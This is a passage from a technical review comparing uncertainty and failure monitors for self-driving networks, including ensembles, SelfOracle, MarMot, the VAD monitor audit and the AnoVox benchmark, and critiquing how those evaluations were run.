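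The recordings contained 265 failures in three groups. The first group occurred in extreme weather, often combined with darkness. The second occurred in rain, fog or snow without a strong change in light. The third occurred in sunshine, but the researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the training of the car's steering network.

If R is the share of failures that an alarm preceded and P is the share of alarms that preceded a failure, the measure of success was

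F₃ = 10·P·R / (9·P + R)

This measure weights missed failures much more heavily than false alarms. The table shows it as a percentage, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure. ThirdEye is a monitor based on attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the steering.

| Score | Extreme weather | Mild weather | Faulty network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
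| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

Ensembles outperformed reconstruction most when the steering network was faulty. The images in those tests showed an ordinary sunny road, which the autoencoder could reconstruct well. The ensemble members were sound networks, not copies of the faulty one, so they couldn't detect the fault directly either. They probably disagreed because the faulty network steered the car into positions near the edge of the road that the training drives rarely included.

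In mild weather, light fog may change most pixels only slightly but hide the edge of the lane, which matters far more for steering than for reconstructing the image. In extreme weather, nearly the whole image changes, and SelfOracle did better than the ensembles of five and ten models. Both ensembles caught every failure, but only 42% of their alarms were correct, compared with 72% for SelfOracle.

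A poor alarm can still have a high F₃ score. If a fifth of all windows preceded a failure, an alarm that never stopped would have P = 0.2 and R = 1, and would score 71%. Grewal and colleagues also chose each method's best settings and threshold using the same failures on which they report results, so the figures are optimistic. Each group included only one sunny simulation, so the precision values depend on very little familiar driving.

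Five copies of DAVE-2 needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, less than SelfOracle's 12.8. But each copy takes up only about 5 megabytes, so this timing is a poor guide to how much computation five large world models would need.

### Much the same recordings, the opposite ranking

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, had already compared ensembles, dropout and SelfOracle, with different results. Their own monitor, MarMot, checks whether a steering network is consistent with itself. It mirrors the camera image left to right and feeds both versions to the network, which should steer equally far in opposite directions. The score is

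u = | steering for the image + steering for the mirrored image |

If the network steers 5° left for an image, it should steer 5° right for the mirror image. If it steers only 1° right, the score is 4°. Other versions darken or blur the image, raise its contrast or add noise, which should not change the steering. None of these versions needs a second trained network.

They used DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator and a small physical rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits at up to 0.4 metres per second. Some of the rover's failures came from digital corruption of its images, such as noise, blur or artificial fog. Others came from physical changes to its surroundings, such as an obstacle, a flashlight or a covered line. The table gives the share of failures that each monitor flagged. Where there are two figures, there is one for each circuit.

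| Cause of failure | Mirror test | Ensemble of 10 | Variational autoencoder | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, corrupted images | 35%, 65% | 31%, 37% | 9%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Rover, changed surroundings | 44%, 56% | 11%, 11% | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Rover, faulty network | 100%, 100% | 53%, 33% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% |
| Simulator, bad weather | 54% | 26% | 100% | 17% |
| Simulator, faulty network | 43% | 22% | 79% | 46% |

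On the rover, the ensemble did better than reconstruction when the images were corrupted or the network was faulty. One possible reason is that several corruptions, including blur, lower contrast and fog, make an image simpler and so easier to reconstruct. In the simulator, reconstruction did better than the ensemble, even when the network was faulty.

These results conflict with the 2024 comparison, even though thirty of the bad-weather drives came from the same public collection. On those drives, Grewal and colleagues report that an ensemble of ten caught 92% of failures and SelfOracle caught 84%. Ayerdi and colleagues, who added one drive through a day-night cycle, report 26% for the ensemble and 100% for SelfOracle.

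The two teams processed the scores differently. Grewal and colleagues kept the highest score in each window and took the threshold from a fitted distribution. Ayerdi and colleagues combined the scores of ten successive images, which dampens short spikes, and set the threshold 10% above the highest score seen in familiar driving. The thresholds alone cannot explain the different results, because the autoencoder also had a higher AUROC than the ensemble in MarMot's test (0.900 against 0.732), and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The teams also trained their own ensembles and selected failures differently. Whichever of these choices mattered most, together they affected the ranking more than the difference between an ensemble and an autoencoder did.

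False alarms are also hard to judge from the simulator test, because Ayerdi and colleagues counted them on a recording from the training set. Even on that recording, the autoencoder raised alarms on 17% of the familiar stretches on average.

Of these tests, the ones that changed the rover's surroundings are closest to a strange event on a real road, and the results were poor. The ensemble flagged one of only nine recordings on each circuit. In the image corruption tests, the rover left the track about five to seven seconds after the corruption began, and every monitor did much worse if it had to raise the alarm one or two seconds before the rover left.

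Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded changes that the rover coped with. The ensemble raised no alarms for harmless corruptions or harmless changes to the surroundings, while the mirror test raised an alarm in half of the laps with harmless corruptions on one circuit. The ensemble's AUROC for separating harmful changes in the surroundings from harmless ones was 0.69 on one circuit and 0.37 on the other, but the samples were too small to show whether it can separate them at all.

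A mirror test might work on an RSSM by checking whether it predicts mirrored futures when given mirrored images and steering. The model would need a second memory for the mirrored stream, because its output depends on everything it has received so far. But traffic isn't symmetric, since everyone drives on the same side of the road.

### Recognising a new road layout and coping with it

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) changed the road layout rather than the weather. They trained driving models in one CARLA town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which were in that town.

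Each of their networks receives the scene and outputs a probability density over the path that an expert driver would take. It is not a world model, because it predicts the expert's path but not what the car will observe. For a plan y in scene x, the uncertainty is the variance of the log-density across an ensemble:

u(y) = Varₖ[ ln qₖ(y | x) ]

The planner can also use the ensemble to choose a plan. The cautious version gives each plan the lowest log-density that any member assigns to it, then picks the plan for which this value is highest. In an invented example, three networks judge two ways to enter a roundabout:

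| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the middle | −2 | −30 | −25 | −30 | 149 |
| Round the circle | −9 | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0.7 |

A car that used only network 1 would drive straight across. The cautious planner chooses the circle, because no network considers it very unlikely.

To test how well uncertainty flags unfamiliar situations, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per model that ended in a crash and recorded the model's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. In their plot, the ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the negative log-density from a single network could not be used to predict the crashes. The two scores were tested on different scenes because each model was evaluated on its own crashes.

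The next table shows how often the car reached its destination without breaking a rule or having an accident.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic member | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic member | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Taking disagreement between the networks into account helped in all three settings, but even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout trials. Disagreement is enough to detect the roundabout, but driving round it requires the networks to score a workable plan above the alternatives, which is difficult if none of them was trained on a curve of that kind.

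In a second version, the ensemble hands over to an expert whenever the variance of the chosen plan passes a threshold, and then learns from what the expert does. The simulator's autopilot served as the expert, and success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. The cautious planner makes this check less sensitive, though. In the invented example, it chooses the plan on which the networks agree, so the variance is only 0.7 and there is no handover. That is appropriate if the circle is the right plan, but the networks could also agree on a wrong one.

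The benchmark also shows that a new town is not necessarily a large shift. According to Filos and colleagues, two earlier driving systems completed almost every route when their developers trained them in one CARLA town and tested them in another. On the roundabouts, one of these systems succeeded in 8% of trials and the other in 20%.

*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a variational world model. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models to predict the next state and the reward from an overhead map of the traffic, an action and a random latent variable. The design follows Henaff and colleagues' highway model, so it has no learned transition model over latent states. A planner simulates many possible drives with these models and favours those with high predicted reward. A pessimistic variant uses only the drives simulated by the ensemble member that predicts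 the least reward overall.

| Setting | Standard planner | Pessimistic planner | Planner with a non-random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic on Interstate 80 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| Left turn in CARLA, familiar starting positions | 63% | 50% | 27% |
| Left turn in CARLA, new starting positions | 43% | 53% | 20% |

The figures are success rates. The random latent variable improved them in every setting, because a model without randomness averages over the different things other drivers might do. Pessimism lowered success in familiar conditions and seemed to raise it after the shift. But each CARLA setting had only 30 scenarios, so the pessimistic planner's lead after the shift comes from three scenarios and could easily be chance. The shift was also mild, since only the starting positions changed.

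On the motorway, the pessimistic planner seldom changed lanes. The other cars were replayed from recordings and could not react to it, and some ran into it from behind. Henaff and colleagues' policy, trained with a penalty on dropout variance, did better there, with a success rate of 70%. Diehl and colleagues measured how well the car drove but did not test whether disagreement between the models could flag unfamiliar situations.

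### What speed and the planned path already reveal

A score that predicts failures well may do no better than a much simpler one. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) checked this for VAD on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore. VAD is a network that turns camera images into a simplified map of lanes and road users, then plans the car's path. Like a variational world model, it compresses the scene into internal features that a monitor can use, though it is not itself such a model.

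A plan counted as a failure if it was, on average, more than 2 m from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. A small network trained on labelled failures predicted them from 512 of VAD's internal features with an AUROC of 0.868. A network of the same kind reached 0.924 using only 24 numbers: nine for the car's own state, such as its speed, three for the navigation command and twelve for the planned path. Adding the internal features to these did not help, so the 0.868 is not good evidence for monitoring the inside of the model.

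| What counts as failure | Internal features | 24 plain numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | |

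Speed is so informative because fast driving produces more failures under this definition, whether or not the scene is unusual. The planned path has six points, half a second apart, so the average point is 1.75 seconds ahead. If the planner misjudges the speed by v metres per second, the average distance error is 1.75·v metres, which exceeds the 2 m threshold once v is above 1.14. That is a speed error of less than 8% for a car at 15 m/s, but 38% for a car at 3 m/s.

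The planned path also helps define most of these failures, which gives the plain numbers an advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore added the two failures in the bottom rows, which depend on the positions of road edges and other road users. The monitor with the plain numbers had no access to those positions, yet the internal features still gave no clear benefit.

They also measured how unusual VAD's features were compared with those from training, without using any failure labels. This measure is close to the density scores on latent states discussed for world models. It predicted a path error or a collision at or near chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 for the image features and 0.526 for features arranged as a view from above. A similar score did better on LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps, where it predicted inaccurate lanes with an AUROC of up to 0.729. Trained monitors reached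 0.780 using the internal features and 0.825 using only the finished map.

Given these results, anyone who claims that an uncertainty score predicts driving failures should compare it with a monitor that uses only the car's speed, commands and planned path, and show that adding the score improves that monitor. Any advantage must also hold among similar manoeuvres. The navigation command alone predicted wrong headings with an AUROC of 0.795, because headings go wrong more often in turns, and on strongly curved paths every monitor performed close to chance.

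None of the tests from 2019 to 2024 includes such a baseline. In the Udacity simulator, the car drove at a roughly constant speed, so speed would have indicated little, but the steering angle might have shown that the car was in a difficult bend. Without this comparison, it is unknown how much of the ensembles' success comes from recognising bends.

Epistemic uncertainty could still be useful despite the audit's results. The audit's validation drives came from the same cities as its training drives, and most of the failures were ordinary planning errors. The monitors also learned from thousands of labelled examples, which don't exist for events that nobody has recorded. If VAD failed to detect an overturned lorry, it would plan to drive straight on at normal speed, and the 24 plain numbers would look the same as on an empty road.

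A fairer test of an uncertainty score would use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar moments, matched by speed, command and planned path. Those three variables could not separate the two groups, so any success would come from the score.

### Odd objects, false alarms and real roads

Unfamiliar weather is a convenient test case because a simulator can produce it easily, but it is easier to detect than a crane or an overturned lorry. Weather changes the whole image and lasts for minutes, whereas a strange object may cover only a few hundred pixels for a few seconds.

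*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for unfamiliar objects, built in the CARLA driving simulator. It places 178 kinds of object in traffic, including animals, furniture, statues and falling trees. In other scenes, the vehicle ahead brakes harder than any vehicle in the training data. An object counts as unfamiliar only if it never appears in the benchmark's own training drives.

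This definition matters because earlier benchmarks often treated an object as strange if it wasn't on a standard list of labelled classes. A dog, for example, might be missing from the list but still appear, unlabelled, in the training images. Bogdoll and colleagues tested a camera-based detector that had performed well on the older benchmarks, and its AUROC on AnoVox was 0.57. A detector for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scored 0.43. Both are segmentation networks, which assign a class to each part of the scene, not world models. The scores were somewhat higher on the raw sensor data than in the grid of half-metre cubes that the benchmark uses to compare different sensors.

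AnoVox labels unusual objects, whereas SelfOracle's test labelled driving failures, so the same alarm can be scored differently. If a car passes a statue beside the road without trouble, an alarm is correct in AnoVox but false in SelfOracle's test. If the car leaves the road at an ordinary bend and no alarm sounds, only SelfOracle's test counts an error. To find out whether a score measures gaps in the training data, a developer needs a different label, such as whether more recordings of similar situations would have improved the prediction.

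These tests also include too little familiar driving. One or two sunny laps, or a few dozen laps of a taped circuit, are too few to tell whether an alarm would stay silent through many hours of ordinary traffic. Drives on the training track also include few of the harmless variations found on real roads, such as wet leaves, low sun and roadside advertisements.

Only some of the tests use real driving data, and few of those measure how well the scores detect unfamiliar scenes. Filos and colleagues used nuScenes to measure how accurately their ensemble predicted human driving, but they could not control how unfamiliar the test scenes were. Diehl and colleagues used real motorway traffic for UMBRELLA but introduced no shift there. DriveOddsBench, by Liu and colleagues, uses real recordings to check calibration but does not separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. The audit did predict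 failures on real drives, but it included no deliberate shift.

The closest driving result for a full RSSM is Kwon and colleagues' obstacle test in CARLA, but it used familiar obstacles, so it does not show whether ensemble disagreement would rise for an unfamiliar one. AnoVox would suit a test of this because it records the car's actions as well as its camera images, ten times a second. A developer could train an RSSM on the normal drives, then compare surprise, reconstruction error and ensemble disagreement on the same unfamiliar objects. The scenes with sudden braking would test the transition model in particular, since the vehicle ahead looks ordinary and only its motion is new.
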